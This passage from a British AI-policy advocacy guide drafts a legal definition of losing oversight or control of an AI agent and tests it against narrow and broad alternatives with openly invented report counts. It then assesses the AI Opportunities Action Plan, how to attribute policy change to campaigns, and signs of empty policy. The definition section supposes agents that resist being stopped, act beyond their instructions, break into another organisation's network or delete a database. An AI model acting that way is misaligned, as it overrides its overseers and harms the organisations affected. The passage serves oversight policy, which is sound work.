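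The second question is a good one to answer in detail, because the phrase is in the clause and nobody has defined it. A response could propose this wording:

> A person has lost oversight or control of an AI agent if:
>
> (a) the agent has done something that its instructions did not authorise, and no security control prevented it;
>
> (b) the agent has continued to act after someone responsible for it tried to stop it; or
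>
> (c) nobody responsible for it can establish, from records made at the time, what it did.

Part (a) is close to the government's description of the problem. In October Narayan told MPs to prepare for incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Part (a) would also cover an agent hijacked by an outsider, since its owner didn't authorise what it then does. Part (c) deals with a company that claims it lost no oversight because it never monitored its agent.

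A narrower definition would use only part (b), while a broader one would cover every action or attempted action outside an agent's instructions. The table uses invented numbers for one year across all regulated companies, on the assumption that the definition decides what they must report.

| Event | Number | Narrow | Broad | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps going after someone tries to stop it | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
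| An agent does something unauthorised, and nobody notices in time to stop it | 60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A database disappears, and the records don't show whether an agent deleted it | 15 | No | No | Yes |
| A filter blocks an unauthorised action | 20,000 | No | Yes | No |
| **Total reports** | | **5** | **20,065** | **80** |

Under the narrow definition, officials would never hear about an agent that broke into another organisation's network over a weekend when nobody was watching. The broad definition would cover the break-in, but officials would have to find it among more than 20,000 reports, nearly all of them about filters that worked.

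The response should admit a weakness in the proposed wording. People give agents vague instructions, such as "clear the backlog", and it may be unclear whether these authorise deleting 4,000 blood-test orders. The guidance could say that an instruction authorises only what a reasonable person giving it would expect. The data protection regulator has also suggested that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions, which would make part (a) much easier to apply.

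An amendment to the reporting clause, moved by the Conservative MP Ben Spencer in February, offers an alternative. It covered machine learning "failure modes not previously observed in the relevant sector", including those whose effects someone had prevented (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Limiting reports to new kinds of failure would reduce the number of reports and still include important near misses. But a hospital can't know what has already gone wrong at every other hospital, so it would be better for officials to decide which failures are new after they receive the reports.

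A good response gives officials a definition they can copy into a regulation, examples to test it on and a fair account of who would object. If a campaign letter says only that Britain must take rogue AI seriously and that the definition should be strong, officials can record that view but can't put it into a regulation. A company that runs AI agents could improve its response further by counting how many events in last year's logs each definition would have caught, which officials can't do themselves.

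### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The best-documented British example of what happens to a proposal after it is accepted is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which concerns growth rather than safety. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, asked the investor Matt Clifford to write it in July 2024. The plan appeared on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations, and the government said the same day that it would take all of them forward. A year later, the government said it had met 38.

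That is a good rate for any government plan, but it comes from ministers' assessment of their own work. Public records on five of the recommendations show more mixed results.

Clifford asked for a long-term plan for computing infrastructure within six months, backed by a ten-year investment commitment. The plan came out on 17 July 2025, almost on time, but the government's capital budgets ran only to 2029–30. He also asked for AI Growth Zones, and ministers had named five by January 2026, although a named zone may not yet have a working data centre. He wanted a scholarship programme for undergraduates and master's students on the scale of the Rhodes or Fulbright schemes, but the government created a scheme for master's students only.

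The recommendation on AISI was to "support and grow" it. Ministers supported it but planned a slightly smaller budget for 2026–27 than for the year before, and extra money came only in October 2026. The fifth recommendation was to reform copyright law so that developers could train models on more material. Ministers consulted on this and ended up without a preferred option.

So by early 2026 one of the five had clearly happened, three had partly happened and one had not happened. Five is too small a sample to show that the figure of 38 is wrong, and some of the missing parts may take longer than a year. The larger problem is that the count gives a published strategy the same weight as a supercomputer.

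Ministers found the plan easy to accept partly because they had commissioned it and chosen the author. Most of the recommendations were for things government already had the power to do, and they were meant to produce growth, which ministers wanted to talk about. Several used verbs such as "explore" and "continue". The plan also arrived five months before a spending review, when departments were looking for things to bid for. Very few of the recommendations disadvantaged anyone outside government. The main exception was the recommendation on copyright, which musicians and newspapers organised against.

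Someone proposing a safety measure can copy the timing, use existing powers and try to get a minister to commission the work. It is much harder to avoid imposing burdens, because any duty on developers is a burden to them. If the government accepts every recommendation in a safety plan on the day it is published, the plan has probably left out the difficult ones.

### Working out who caused a change

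The government accepted all of Clifford's recommendations, but ministers were already planning some of what followed, so his recommendations may not have caused all of it. His influence is most plausible on computing, because ministers dropped the Edinburgh supercomputer five months before his plan and revived it five months after. But the university and the Scottish government also wanted the machine.

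The first step is to establish the order of events. Spencer's amendment to the bill's reporting clause is a good small test case, because outside experts also proposed changes to that clause in written evidence to the committee. The first amendment paper on UK Parliament's list is dated 27 January, and the first written evidence is dated 3 February. Spencer's was amendment 1, so it was probably in the first paper. The published evidence therefore probably did not prompt it, but the experts may have sent him a draft in January, which only their emails or his would show.

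Comparing a government clause with a campaign's draft can help show whether the government used the draft. If both refer to "AI incidents", that is almost no evidence, because the phrase is so common. A shared unusual phrase, an identical list in the same order or a copied mistake is much better evidence, unless both writers took it from a third source.

Interviews with decision-makers provide information that documents leave out, but an official who is asked "Did our report help?" will usually say yes out of politeness. Julia Coffman and Ehren Reed describe a better method, the bellwether interview, in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* (2009). The interviewer asks well-informed people about a policy area without telling them in advance which issue or group the evaluation concerns, and notes whether they mention it unprompted.

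The evaluator should then look for other causes, such as a cyber attack, a change of minister or a company that wanted the same thing, and estimate what would have happened without the campaign. It is best to write this estimate down before the campaign starts, because a group that has worked hard for a change tends to think it less likely to have happened without them.

Giving a group full credit for every adopted proposal can be badly misleading. Suppose one group runs 20 campaigns like the one for AISI's budget in the earlier comparison, each raising the chance of adoption from 60 to 70 per cent. On average, 14 proposals will be adopted, but 12 would have been adopted without the group. A second group runs 20 campaigns like the one for the whistleblowing order, each raising the chance from 10 to 35 per cent. On average, only seven of its proposals will be adopted, but just two would have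 been adopted anyway.

If each campaign costs £100,000, both groups spend £2 million. If they take full credit for every success, the first appears to spend £143,000 per change and the second £286,000. Counting only the changes they caused, the first spends £1 million per change and the second £400,000. The first group has overstated its value sevenfold, and a funder who counted successes would have chosen the less cost-effective group.

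Credit is also hard to divide. If a change needed both one group's campaign and another group's technical paper, each group can truthfully say that the change wouldn't have happened without its work. A funder who adds the two claims together will count one change twice.

### Signs that a policy is empty

Some policies go wrong more quietly than the age checks of 2017, because nobody ever cancels them.

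| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The announcement only promises to "consider" or "explore" | Ask what the minister will decide, and by when |
| No budget | Get an MP to ask which department's budget will pay, and for how many years |
| No named owner | Ask a committee chair to write to the likeliest minister and ask who will sign the regulations |
| No commencement date | Before the Act passes, ask a peer to propose one; afterwards, ask every few months what is holding it up |
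| No published results | Suggest two or three figures the department could publish each year, and request them under the Freedom of Information Act if it refuses |

The government's AI security announcement of 12 October 2026 had several of these signs. According to ITPro, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that its main verbs were "considered", "explored" and "looked at". *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) came from four bodies: the Cabinet Office, AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department for digital and culture.

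But within three weeks ministers had tabled the clause and funded the National Agentic Security Unit. Vague verbs in an announcement are weak evidence that the government won't act, because officials may still be negotiating. They are much stronger evidence if ministers are still using them six months later. By mid-April 2027 it will be reasonable to ask whether the unit has a head and staff, and whether ministers have opened the consultation on the regulations. If the consultation hasn't opened, the group with a draft definition should send it to the bill team anyway, since officials will still be choosing the questions.
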